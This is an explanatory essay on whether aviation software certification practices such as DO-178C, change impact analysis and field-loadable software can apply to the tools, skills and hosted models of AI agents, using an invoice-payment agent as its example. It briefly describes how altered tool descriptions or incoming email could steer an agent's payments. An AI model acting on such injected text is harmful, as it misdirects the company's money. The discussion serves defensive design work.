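# Which high-assurance provenance practices could transfer to agentic AI deployments

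## How an AI agent acquires tools and models while it runs

Software provenance is a checkable record of where a piece of software came from, who made it and how. Nearly every organisation runs code that outsiders wrote, and some have strict procedures to account for it. Aircraft makers take their software, including code they buy, through certification before it flies. Suppliers of other products may publish a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. Many companies also restrict which outside packages their developers may use and where they may get them. Organisations developed these practices for software that people assemble before running it.

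AI agents don't follow that order. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with software that lets it use tools, for example to search a database or send a message. It can pick up new tools and written instructions after deployment, sometimes halfway through a task, and the model often runs on another company's computers. How far the older practices carry over depends on how an agent gets its tools, instructions and model.

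### What an agent consists of

The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model text containing standing instructions, the task, and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. All the text available to the model at a given moment is its context. Adding text to the context can change what the agent does, just as adding code can.

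Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, count a model, a harness, tools and servers as the parts of an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, add the tree of code packages the agent depends on and the container image, the bundle the program ships in. They also point out that an engineer can read an ordinary service's code and list the outside calls it may make, but an agent's model chooses its actions and composes the details at run time.

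Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and prepares a payment for a member of staff to release. For reasoning, it uses a hosted model that it reaches over a network. A smaller model that the company has downloaded turns scanned invoices into text. The company's accounting supplier runs a remote server that offers tools for looking up orders and drafting payments. A volunteer wrote the instructions for checking invoices and shared them online, and ordinary code packages connect these parts. The parts enter at build, at installation, at the start of a session and in the middle of a task.

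### Build and installation

At build time, the company's developers write a harness or adopt an existing one and choose code packages, such as one for opening PDF files and another for network requests. Each package usually brings in others. A build tool copies the harness and all the packages into an image, which stays the same until someone rebuilds it. The company holds every file, so it can compute a hash of each one, a short value that changes if the file changes.

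Installation adds the parts specific to this deployment. An administrator downloads the document-reading model, a large file of numbers, and stores it on the company's own machine. Nobody can read those numbers like source code, but the administrator can hash the file like any other. The administrator also copies the volunteer's invoice instructions, which come as a skill. Agent Skills describes an open format in which a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions for the agent. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents.

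The company has only an address for the accounting server and a name for the hosted model, both stored in a settings file. It has no copy of the server's software or of the model itself.

The address belongs to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a shared standard through which programs offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the agent application as a host that creates a separate client for each server it connects to. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes local servers, which typically run on the user's machine, from remote ones, which run on the service's infrastructure. A company can hash a local server's program, but a common way to start a local server is a one-line command that fetches the program from a public registry. If that command names no exact version, starting a session may also install new code.

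### The start of a session

Before any invoice arrives, the harness adds the name and description of every installed skill to the context, but not yet the skill's instructions. For tools, it requests a list from the accounting server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool accepts.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can discover and invoke tools automatically, guided by its context. A tool's description is therefore itself a component. If the accounting supplier rewords the description of its payment tool to recommend it for disputed invoices too, the agent may start drafting payments for them, even though no file on the company's machines has changed. Tools may also carry annotations, which are optional labels about their behaviour. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from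 a trusted server.

The tool list can change over time and can differ with the credentials the agent presents. The July 2026 revision made these changes somewhat easier to follow. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another and that each list now carries a freshness time, which a client can use to decide when to request the list again. The specification's sample reply sets this at five minutes. Servers should also return tools in a consistent order. The stated purpose is efficient caching, but a consistent order also helps a company that compares a hash of today's list with yesterday's. That comparison covers only the wording, so it would not detect a supplier replacing the code behind a tool without changing its description.

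Servers should announce changes to clients that have asked for such notices. The effect depends on the host. A user of Cursor's command-line coding agent reported, in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, that the program ignored the notice and found new tools only after a restart. The same change by a supplier could therefore reach one customer's agent during a task and another's only after a restart.

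### The middle of a task

When an invoice arrives, the document-reading model extracts its text. The hosted model matches the task to the description of the invoice skill and requests that the harness open SKILL.md. The full instructions then enter the context for the first time.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates this process with a skill for PDF files. The model reads SKILL.md, then reads a second file it refers to, about filling in forms. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts form fields. The agent can run the script without loading it into the context, so it may run code that the model has never read. The invoice skill might work the same way, with a separate file for foreign currencies. An agent that had handled only domestic suppliers for months would open that file when the first foreign invoice arrived, so watching the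 agent during those months would have revealed nothing about the file.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the stored skill from the skill in use during a particular run. A list of installed skills shows what was available to the agent, but only a record of the run shows which skills the agent loaded, and even that record does not prove that it followed their instructions. The paper also notes an MCP extension that lets a server supply skills, so a skill's folder need not have been on the company's machine at installation.

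Tools can also be added after an agent starts running, largely to save tokens (the small units of text that models process). GitHub estimates that a few dozen tool definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before the agent has done any work, and long lists of tools make it harder for the agent to choose well. GitHub's command-line agent can start with built-in tools and look up the rest when a task needs them. OpenAI's *Using tools* describes two forms of a similar feature. In one, OpenAI searches among tools that the developer has declared in the request. In the other, the developer's application does the search and returns the result, which can include tools that the original request did not contain. A reviewer can inspect the declared tools in advance, but for the second form has to examine whatever the application searches.

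The hosted model takes part in every turn of the loop, and it is the part of the agent the company knows least about. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, stay fixed for any given model ID. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks the words of each reply, can still change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a March 2026 update to the image encoder of GPT-5.4, which fixed a small bug, and tells customers they don't need to do anything. A company that sent scanned invoices straight to GPT-5.4 would then have been using a slightly different model under the same name.

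Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated it in May, June and August 2026, while recommending a specific model for production work.

The model can also change partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that automated checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files, and that a flagged request may go to a less capable model. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default and notify the user. Developers who call the model from their own software must set up switching themselves; otherwise, the flagged request stops. Because the checks cover much of virology, an invoice for virology supplies could conceivably trigger one.

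Those switches are visible, but Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's use for AI research before reversing the policy. Invoice matching is far removed from AI research, but the episode matters because a customer who doesn't hold the model's files has little to inspect when its behaviour shifts. Kainan and Hershman's proposed log format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, but both are optional, to be completed "if known".

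Providers also decide when to retire a model. Anthropic promises on its *Claude Fable 5* page not to retire the model before June 9, 2027. OpenAI gave customers using older image models six months' notice in *Deprecations* that it would remove them on December 1, 2026. A company that wants to keep its agent unchanged will still have to replace the hosted model at some point.

The table sets out what the invoice company, or one like it, can check for each kind of component.

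| Component | When it enters or changes | Does the company hold the file? | What the company can hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages | Build | Yes | Every file |
| Downloaded model | Installation | Yes | The weights file |
| Skill | Installation; instructions load mid-task | Yes, once copied | The whole folder, scripts included |
| Local MCP server | Installation or session start | Yes | The program, once fetched |
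| Tool descriptions | Session start; again when the list changes | Only the text received | That text |
| Remote MCP server | Whenever its operator updates it | No | None of the server's code |
| Hosted model | Whenever the provider updates it | No | Nothing; the company has only a name |

### Identity, provenance and assurance

When people ask whether a component is safe, they often merge three questions: whether it is the component they meant to use, unaltered (identity and integrity); where it came from (provenance); and whether evidence justifies confidence that it will do what it should and nothing harmful (assurance). The invoice skill shows how far the usual tools go towards answering each.

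Suppose an accountant at the company reads and approves the skill, then has a colleague compute its hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Adding a full stop to the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its hash from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. The harness can be set to accept only the approved hash, a rule engineers call a pin. If somebody later changes one digit in the skill's payment threshold, the hash will no longer match and the harness will reject the folder.

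The hash must come from a reliable source. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes an early scheme in which publishers post a SHA-256 hash next to each skill and recompute it whenever the skill changes. This catches accidental damage, but an intruder who controls the website can replace both the skill and its hash. The accountant's own record of the approved version does not have this weakness.

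A digital signature ties the file to a person or organisation. The skill's author signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this version. An attestation adds a signed claim about the file. In the in-toto format, which Kainan and Hershman build on, the statement contains the hash of its subject, the type of claim and the claim itself. For the invoice skill, the claim might be that a particular build service packaged the folder with this hash from a particular revision of the author's repository.

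Provenance can be recorded in a form that a machine can check. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something was produced. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to an art historian's record of who has owned a painting. The npm registry for JavaScript packages already makes this record public when a package's publisher supplies it. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the record includes the build environment, the source revision, the build file and an entry in a public ledger.

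Provenance does not show whether the skill gives sound advice about paying invoices. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that established provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Kainan and Hershman make a similar point about signatures, which show that a known signer produced an unaltered statement but not that the statement is true or complete. An honest author can sign a skill that mishandles credit notes. Assurance has to come from other evidence, such as reading the instructions, testing them on old invoices and checking the resulting payments. A script that the accounts department has tested thoroughly may deserve more confidence than a new one with complete provenance, even if nobody remembers who wrote the tested script.

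Checks on the agent as a whole can also miss changes to its components. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a system can correctly identify an agent, authorise its actions and record them all even after somebody has replaced one of the agent's dependencies with a compromised version. They treat what an agent consists of, and whether that has changed, as a separate question.

### Four views of what to control

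One view, drawn from aviation, is that the company should approve the whole configuration (the exact versions and settings in use) and examine every later change before it takes effect. Supporters of bills of materials emphasize publishing an inventory, so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, everyone who depends on it can find out. A third approach is to control what the agent may load, through approved sources, pins and lists of permitted components.

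The remaining view gives less weight to a component's origin and limits what any component can do. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule allowing an agent to reach the payments service doesn't specify which payments it may make. On this view, the company should decide that first. It could cap amounts, for example, or allow payments only to bank accounts already on file. Such limits would apply no matter who wrote the invoice skill.

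## How DO-178C approves third-party code in aircraft

Aviation is a long-established example of approving a complete configuration before using it. The company applying for approval, which regulators call the applicant, must account for all the software on board, including operating systems and libraries it bought or downloaded.

Most applicants show that their software complies with the airworthiness regulations by following DO-178C, a standard that the US non-profit RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The standard is not a law. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one. An applicant may propose another method, but one that chooses the circular's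 method must follow it in all applicable respects.

The FAA approves software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. In a report for the FAA, *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study*, Krodel (2001) found that some vendors nevertheless claimed full compliance for their code because a single aircraft product had used it at an undemanding software level.

### How the severity of a failure sets the work

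Safety engineers work out what would happen if each aircraft function failed. The worst effect determines the software level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the applicant must meet. Each objective specifies a result, such as "the source code complies with the low-level requirements", and the applicant chooses the method. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it.

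| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | How much code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every part of every condition |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much less safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
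| D | Minor: inconvenience or a slightly smaller margin | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The required work drops most between Levels C and D, because Level D omits most of the objectives about the program's internals. At Levels A through D, the applicant first describes its methods in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and later reports the outcome in a Software Accomplishment Summary.

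### One requirement, from design to test

Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and could be disastrous in flight. In *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) give the example of a system requirement that blocks reverse thrust unless the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. The matching high-level software requirement is to set a signal named REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when bit 7 at a certain memory address is zero. An engineer who compares the two cannot tell whether TRUE blocks or allows reverse thrust, or whether zero means that the weight is on or off the wheels. A wrong guess could block reverse thrust on the runway and allow it in the air. The signal from the wheels may also flicker at touchdown, which neither requirement covers. The engineer has to settle these points before recording a trace, a documented link between the two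 requirements that a reviewer can follow in both directions.

Low-level requirements come next, with enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. One might require the software to read the wheel sensor every 20 milliseconds and accept a new value only after three equal readings. The team links each part of the programmer's code to the low-level requirement it implements. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code, so that a programmer's misreading of the requirements does not affect the tests.

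Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercise. Suppose the software blocks reverse thrust if the aircraft is airborne or the wheel sensor has failed. At Level C every statement must run at least once, and one test with the aircraft airborne would achieve that. At Level B the whole condition must also be false in at least one test, so the testers add a case with the aircraft on the ground and the sensor working. Neither test shows that a failed sensor blocks reverse thrust by itself. Level A therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. That requires a third test, on the ground with a failed sensor. A condition with *n* independent parts needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while exhaustive testing would need 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

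Any code the tests never reach needs an explanation. The testers may have missed a case, or someone may have forgotten to write down a requirement. The code may also be dead, meaning a design error left it unreachable, and the team should remove it. Or it may be deactivated, meaning it was included on purpose but is switched off in this aircraft. The applicant must then show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

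Coverage analysis will not reveal unrequested code that runs every time. Romanski and colleagues describe a door controlled by two electrical pulses, one to release the latch and one to push the door open. Engineers rebuilt the system with a faster computer and a more responsive latch, which closed before the door could move. A programmer fixed this by adding a delay loop that held the latch open longer, without telling anyone. The extra current heated a wire and created a fire hazard. Every test of the door would have run the delay loop, so coverage would have looked complete. Tracing the code to its requirements would have exposed the loop, because no requirement called for a delay.

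### Code the applicant did not write

According to *Software Reuse*, a handbook chapter, most aviation software projects derive from existing systems. The FAA sets an order of checks for software it approved under an older version of DO-178. The applicant first looks for safety problems in service and for open problem reports, and plans how to resolve them. The applicant then confirms that the old software level is high enough for the new use. If the software needs no modification, the original approval can stand.

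Commercial off-the-shelf software usually has no such approval to reuse. Krodel studied it under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and concluded that typical products could meet Levels C and D but would have difficulty meeting Levels A and B. Many vendors had never heard of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and 25 of the 66 Level A objectives at the time required independence.

Applicants need to know less about how third-party software was developed when its failure would matter less. One manufacturer in the study had built a Level D product for small aircraft on Windows NT and obtained approval without Microsoft's participation or any of its requirements, design documents or code. The manufacturer protected its own data from the operating system, used only the functions it considered safe, and stayed on the same service pack for several years. It had sold more than 200 units.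 To move to a higher level, it planned to ask Microsoft for development data.

The manufacturer argued informally that the huge number of Windows NT installations had exposed its faults, but did not use the argument for certification. DO-178C does allow credit for service history, but Krodel explains that it is hard to earn because problem databases often mix versions and configurations, users report failures vaguely, and vendors have little reason to publicise bad experiences. Past use may also differ from the new use. Even an accurate record resembles a very long random test, which cannot prove that no serious fault remains. Krodel thought that statistical treatment of such records would probably suit only software whose failure would be classed as major or less severe.

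A developer can also prepare a component for reuse from the start. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) covers items such as operating systems and libraries. For every objective, the developer states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about how customers will use the component, and what work is left to them. For example, if the developer assumes that every customer uses the same compiler with the same options, a customer who changes the compiler loses the credit that depended on that assumption.

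Once the FAA has approved a product containing the component, it issues an acceptance letter. Later projects can reuse the component without another FAA review of its data, provided it is unchanged, stays within the letter's limits and raises no new safety or performance concerns. The letter does not approve the component for those projects, and each customer must still test timing, memory use and the connections to its own software. The developer must keep a list of everyone who uses the component, so that makers of other aircraft can learn of a problem found in one. The developer may keep its source code in escrow instead of handing it to customers, but the FAA must be able to inspect it. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing the scheme's costs against uncertain benefits.

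### Rebuilding the missing evidence

Open-source code often comes without the requirements and test records that DO-178C calls for. An applicant may reconstruct them by reverse engineering. Rierson's *Reverse Engineering* records that the standard defines this as developing higher-level software data from existing software data. Certification authorities had misgivings about the practice because an engineer might assume that working code is correct and simply write down what it does. The requirements would then match the code even where the code is wrong.

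The FAA commissioned the study by Romanski and colleagues to establish when the method is acceptable. One of the study's two test cases was the runtime library of GNAT, an open-source compiler for the programming language Ada. The library supplies functions that compiled programs call as they run. AdaCore maintained the library, and Verocel, a company that specialises in certification evidence, rebuilt the records for a reduced version.

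Verocel took the high-level requirements from the Ada 95 reference manual and from AdaCore's description of the parts of the language in use. It worked out the design and the low-level requirements from the source code, then wrote tests from the requirements in the usual way. AdaCore's engineers checked that the reconstruction matched what they had intended. After four audits, the FAA accepted the library for software up to Level A on the Boeing 787. However, Verocel could not get every requirement from the source code, which shows what number a mathematical function returns but not how precise that number ought to be.

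The study also analysed 13 of Verocel's completed projects, about 250,000 lines of code. Engineers had filed 2,064 reports of problems in the two most serious grades. They found 54% of these, more than 1,100, during manual analysis, mostly while working out requirements for code that already ran and had passed informal tests. Automated checks and tests found 23%, but the engineers wrote the full test suite after the manual analysis, so the analysis had the first chance to catch errors. Two of the study's three authors worked for Verocel. Every project had won approval, so the figures don't show how often the method fails.

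The study recommends rejecting low-level requirements that restate the code, since tests based on them would check only that the code does what it does. It also recommends involving subject-matter experts, who can recognise when the software consistently does the wrong thing.

### When the software changes

A change to approved software requires a change impact analysis, which determines what the change affects and what the team must verify again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) sets out the contents, and the FAA's circular on DO-178C adds the verification and the final record. Together they give this sequence:

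1. Identify the released version on which the new one builds.
2. Summarise the changes, and list the problem reports they will fix and any functions they will add or switch on.
3. Check for changes in eight areas: the software level; the development or test environment; the working processes; the development tools; the processor and other hardware; configuration data; interfaces and input or output requirements; and the requirements, design, architecture and code. The last of these includes parts that the change affects without altering them.
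4. For each area that applies, describe the effect and decide what work the team must do.
5. Carry out the verification, and summarise the analysis in the certification plan or the final summary.

The new door latch would have appeared under hardware, and the delay loop under design and code. An analyst following the list would have had reason to check how holding the latch open affected the wiring. This analysis takes place before the new version enters service. Aviation has separate rules for loading the new version onto an aircraft.

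Development tools appear on the list because a faulty one can introduce an error or hide one. In DO-178C, a tool is software that helps people build or check other software, unlike the tools that an agent calls. A team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets the objectives for five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A code generator needs the strictest level, TQL-1, if its output goes unchecked into Level A software in the aircraft. A test tool that could miss an error but not introduce one usually needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 for Level A and B software if the team also relies on its results to skip other work. Verocel qualified its own tools for tracing requirements, running tests and measuring coverage.

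The rule carries over to AI models that help build agents. A model would need no qualification to draft instructions that an accountant checks in full, but it would need qualification to screen new skills in the accountant's place, because nobody else would catch a harmful skill it missed.

### The case for certifying high-consequence agents

The best argument for handling some agents this way is aviation's record with third-party software. The Ada library was accepted in Level A software despite its open-source origin, without anyone having to trust its reputation.

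The process also puts responsibility on the organisation that combines the parts. A supplier cannot know that its delay loop will overheat a wire in somebody else's door, and the volunteer who wrote the invoice skill cannot know which payment tools it will meet. Only the company running the agent sees the combination, so only that company can judge it. Approval in advance makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo, such as a large transfer to a criminal's account, because learning from incidents would mean losing the money first.

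DO-178C's software levels require the most work only where a failure would be most serious, which weakens the objection that the process costs too much. A company could leave an agent that summarises newsletters at Level E and focus on one that moves money. A stronger objection is that DO-178C depends on someone being able to explain the software piece by piece.

### The payments agent under DO-178C

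Suppose the invoice company from the previous section wants its agent to release payments without staff involvement. DO-178C grades danger to aircraft and people rather than money, so the company would need its own scale. Say it judges a wrong payment serious but survivable, and chooses the equivalent of Level C.

The company can meet the planning objectives by describing how it will build and check the agent. It can also write high-level requirements, such as that the agent pays only into bank accounts already on file and matches each invoice to the purchase order for the same goods. It can draw the architecture to show how the harness, the models and the accounting server connect.

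The first objective it cannot meet is "Low-level requirements are developed", the fourth in the standard's table of development objectives. The rule about bank accounts is not a problem if ordinary code in the harness compares the account numbers. But the hosted model matches invoices to orders, and its weights came from training rather than from a programmer implementing detailed written requirements.

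Reverse engineering does not fill this gap. Verocel had readable source code, a public manual describing correct behaviour, and access to the library's maintainers. The invoice company has nothing comparable for either of its models, even the one whose weights it holds. Certifying machine learning therefore requires other kinds of evidence.

The lack of low-level requirements also prevents the company from meeting later objectives. It cannot trace the model's workings to a purpose. It could measure structural coverage of the code that runs the model, but the result would mean little, because a single invoice may exercise nearly all of that code even if the agent matches it incorrectly.

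The invoice skill falls somewhere in between. A reviewer can link each instruction to a company rule and remove any without one, such as an instruction to send copies of invoices to an outside address. This would catch the written equivalent of the delay loop, but no coverage tool can show that the model followed a given instruction.

The result changes if staff still release every payment and the company can justify the equivalent of Level D. Krodel notes that in 1999 the FAA exempted previously developed Level D software from the objectives on low-level requirements and source code, treating them as inherently met. The Windows NT product shows how far an applicant could get at that level without the vendor's records. The company would still have to identify and control the exact software in use, which it cannot do for a hosted model. An arrangement like the escrow for reusable components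 might solve this. The provider could keep the weights private, fix the version, and let an independent inspector confirm which version customers receive.

### What works without a trace to code

Grading by consequence doesn't require access to a component's internals, so it transfers to agents almost unchanged. But the grade has to reflect what the agent can do, and that may expand after approval. If the accounting supplier adds a tool that releases payments, an agent that could previously only draft them may need a higher grade, even though nobody at the company has changed it. The company should either regrade the agent whenever its tool list changes or block new tools until it has.

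Independent review also works well for anything a person can read. The accountant who approves the volunteer's skill is independent of its author, so it matters more whether the accountant knows enough about payments to spot a bad instruction. AdaCore's engineers contributed that kind of subject knowledge to the Ada library. For a model, an independent tester can instead choose test invoices that the agent's developers have not seen.

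A configuration baseline, the recorded set of versions the company approved, transfers only partly because the company cannot hash the hosted model or the accounting server's code. An incomplete baseline is still worth keeping because, after a bad payment, investigators could at least establish which of the recorded files had not changed.

Problem reporting depends on other people's cooperation. The FAA expects users of a reusable component to report problems to its developer. A large model provider could collect such reports and share them with its customers. A volunteer who posts a skill online doesn't know who has copied it, so a company that finds a dangerous instruction in it can warn the author but perhaps not the other users.

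Change impact analysis suits any change that the company learns of in time. If a new version of the skill adds early-payment discounts, the analyst can check which payment rules it affects, whether the foreign-currency instructions still agree with it, and which old invoices to run again. Replacing a retired model would require repeating almost every test, but the provider gives notice, so the company can plan the work. The company can't plan for an update like OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder, because the provider makes it without the customer's approval. The company could run a fixed set of invoices every night and treat any unexplained difference as a problem report, but by then the agent might already have paid real invoices with the changed model.

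## How aircraft software is changed after approval

Airlines often change the software on their aircraft after a regulator has approved it, and some changes need no new approval. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Aircraft Software Configuration Management* (2025), for example, lets operators update navigation databases routinely without a formal modification approval. The US FAA's *Pilot Loading of Aeronautical Database Updates* (2012) removed some database updates from the category of preventive maintenance so that pilots could load them.

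Regulators can allow this because they decide beforehand who may change what, when, and how far. A change outside those limits goes back through change impact analysis. Four of these arrangements have rough counterparts in agents. The four overlap. For example, a data file may also be field-loadable.

### Loading new software on the ground

Field-loadable software is code or data that a technician can load without removing the equipment from the aircraft. In its circular on DO-178C, the FAA asks for protection against corruption and partial loading that is strong enough for the software level. Someone must be able to verify the part number once the software is in the equipment. The design must also prevent anyone from accidentally enabling loading during flight or any other safety-critical phase. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017),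 from the European regulator EASA, has the same rules but refers to "cruising" instead of flight.

Getting a file onto an aircraft is a separate step from running it. A draft of the FAA's *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2022) calls the first step staging and the second loading. For software that arrives electronically, the sequence can run like this:

1. The airline checks the file's digital signature and stores the file on a controlled server.
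2. It transfers the file to a server on board the aircraft, where the file waits without running.
3. An authorised technician loads it into the target equipment, which changes the aircraft's configuration.
4. The technician checks that the new configuration matches the approved one and records the change.

The FAA issued the final circular in August 2023. A separate industry standard, SAE International's *ARINC 835-2 Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025), covers the signatures.

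If the part number is wrong or the integrity check fails, the aircraft should normally stay on the ground. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) made an exception where the aircraft's list of permitted faults allowed it to fly with the affected unit disabled. The 2018 edition replaced that text and deleted its chapters on loading and user modification, partly because the circular on DO-178C now covered the same topics, but the reasoning in the 2017 edition is still useful.

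An agent's closest equivalent is a set of tools and skills that the harness fixes at the start of a session. The invoice company could set its harness to hash each skill folder, each local server's program and the text of the tool list, and not start if anything differs from the approved record. Hashing the whole skill folder would also catch a partial load. If the foreign-currency file had failed to copy, the company would find out at startup rather than when the first foreign invoice arrived.

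New Zealand's aviation authority warns about repair shops that automatically load the latest software into a unit before returning it, because that version may be wrong for the aircraft. An agent has the same problem when a launch command fetches the newest release of a local MCP server. Pinning the server to a specific version prevents this.

An aircraft part number identifies one exact version of a program, but the company has nothing equivalent to check for the software behind the hosted model or the accounting server.

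### Letting the operator modify software

Airlines may change some software themselves without further involvement from the regulator, which the FAA draft says happens "in very limited cases". Guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand puts this user-modifiable software at Level E, where a failure has no safety effect. It adds that a certified tool on the ground generally keeps the changes within the manufacturer's limits.

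Most of the conditions concern the rest of the system. Under the 2017 FAA guidelines, an airline's changes could not affect safety margins, the aircraft's capabilities, the crew's workload, any other software or the protection around the modifiable part. That protection had to meet the highest software level in the system, withstand deliberate and accidental breaches, and work without any action by the airline. Software that could no longer meet these conditions lost its user-modifiable status and needed design approval.

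Some skills and prompts could be candidates, since an accountant can edit them in plain language. An instruction about the tone of emails to suppliers seems harmless enough to pass the aviation test, but one about when an invoice matches an order would fail it because it affects which payments go out.

Aircraft designers can use partitioning to stop one piece of software from interfering with another, but a model reads the email instructions and the invoice-matching rules together in the same context. If someone adds "treat small price differences as settled" to the email instructions, the agent might start accepting invoices that it would previously have questioned. A standing instruction never to alter the matching rules would not count as protection, because nothing forces the model to obey it.

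The company could get closer to the aviation arrangement by writing the emails in a separate model call that has no payment tools and whose output goes only into an email. Staff could then edit the email instructions without risking a wrong payment, although a bad edit might still produce an embarrassing email. For the invoice skill, code in the harness could cap each payment and check the bank account regardless of the skill's instructions. That would limit the damage from a bad edit, but the agent could still pay a known supplier for goods that never arrived, so edits to the invoice skill still need review.

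The 2017 guidelines also covered information that user-modifiable software shows to the crew. Unless the crew could easily tell it apart from approved information, the display had to label it "advisory data only". The label had to come from a part of the system that the airline could not modify, and the crew had to be able to check the information against another source. The invoice company can copy this for as long as staff release the payments. The harness, rather than the model, would mark each proposed match as advice and show the original invoice and order beside it.

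### Switching approved options on and off

Option-selectable software contains functions that the flight crew or ground staff can activate. The FAA definition covers approved components and approved combinations of them. The New Zealand guidance adds that the design should protect against accidentally selecting an unsafe configuration.

For an agent, the options would be tools, and combinations matter at least as much. A tool that reads incoming email and a tool that drafts payments may each be safe alone. Together they give a stranger's message a way to influence a payment. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, too many to examine properly, so the company might approve just three:

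- a domestic set, with order lookup and payment drafting;
- an overseas set, which adds exchange rates;
- a disputes set, which can read and send email but cannot draft payments.

Before approving a set of tools, the company has to test them together. In its proposed guidance *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), the regulator EASA expected that switching one function on or off through a configuration file would not change how any other function behaves. Engineers can work towards that by examining the code. But when the company adds an exchange-rate tool to an agent, it also adds the tool's description to the context, which may change how the model uses the order-lookup tool. The company also has to recheck any set that includes remote tools, because their code can change without the company noticing.

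### Changing data without changing code

A parameter data item is a set of values, held in a file, that changes how a program behaves without changing the program itself. Examples include a table of engine figures and a file that switches functions on. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C introduced the category.

The standard has two objectives for checking these files, and a user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explained the difference in a 2022 topic paper. The first applies at Levels A to D. It requires the file to have the structure that the high-level requirements define, with nothing extra, and each value to be correct and consistent with the others. The second applies only at Levels A to C and requires evidence that verification covered every element of the file. The forum compares this objective to structural coverage of code.

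EASA described two ways to approve such a file. If it shares the program's part number, the applicant certifies the file and the program together. If it has its own part number, an operator can receive a new file without a new program, but the applicant must first document the type and permitted range of each value, provide a safeguard against the program using a file that doesn't comply, and verify the program for any file the applicant intends to certify. EASA later dropped this guidance because DO-178C covered the subject.

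Verifying a whole range is practical when the values are simple. Suppose the invoice company keeps its payment cap in a file, as a whole number of euros from 0 to 5,000, and the harness compares each payment with it. Testers could try caps of 0, 5,000 and a value in between, with payments just below and above each cap, and confirm that the harness rejects a cap of 5,001. An engineer can see from the code that the same comparison handles every permitted cap, so these few tests can cover the whole range.

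Adjustable values, called trims, are harder to test when they interact. The 2017 FAA guidelines warned that testing each trim throughout its range was generally not enough. Five trims with 20 settings each need only 100 tests if each trim is tested separately, but they have 3.2 million combinations. The FAA generally expected applicants to use specific sets of trims that they had verified together.

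Free text is harder to test, only partly because it has so many possible values. A 30-word tool description drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>120</sup> possible wordings, most of them nonsense. A 64-bit number also has far too many values to test them all, but testers can test a selection of them because numbers come in order and the code shows where its treatment of them changes. Descriptions have no such order, and two that differ by one word, such as "Use for invoices that staff have approved" and "Use for invoices that staff have not approved", could lead to opposite payment decisions. No one can read a model's weights to find out which descriptions it will treat alike. The company can therefore approve one exact description and record its hash, but it cannot approve a range of descriptions.

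The company can, however, reduce how much depends on free text. A tool's inputs often include bounded values, such as an amount or a choice of currencies, which testers can check in the usual way. If the skill contains a threshold for extra checks, the company could move that number into a file that the harness reads and enforces. An accountant could then raise the threshold from €500 to €800 without anyone having to review the skill again.

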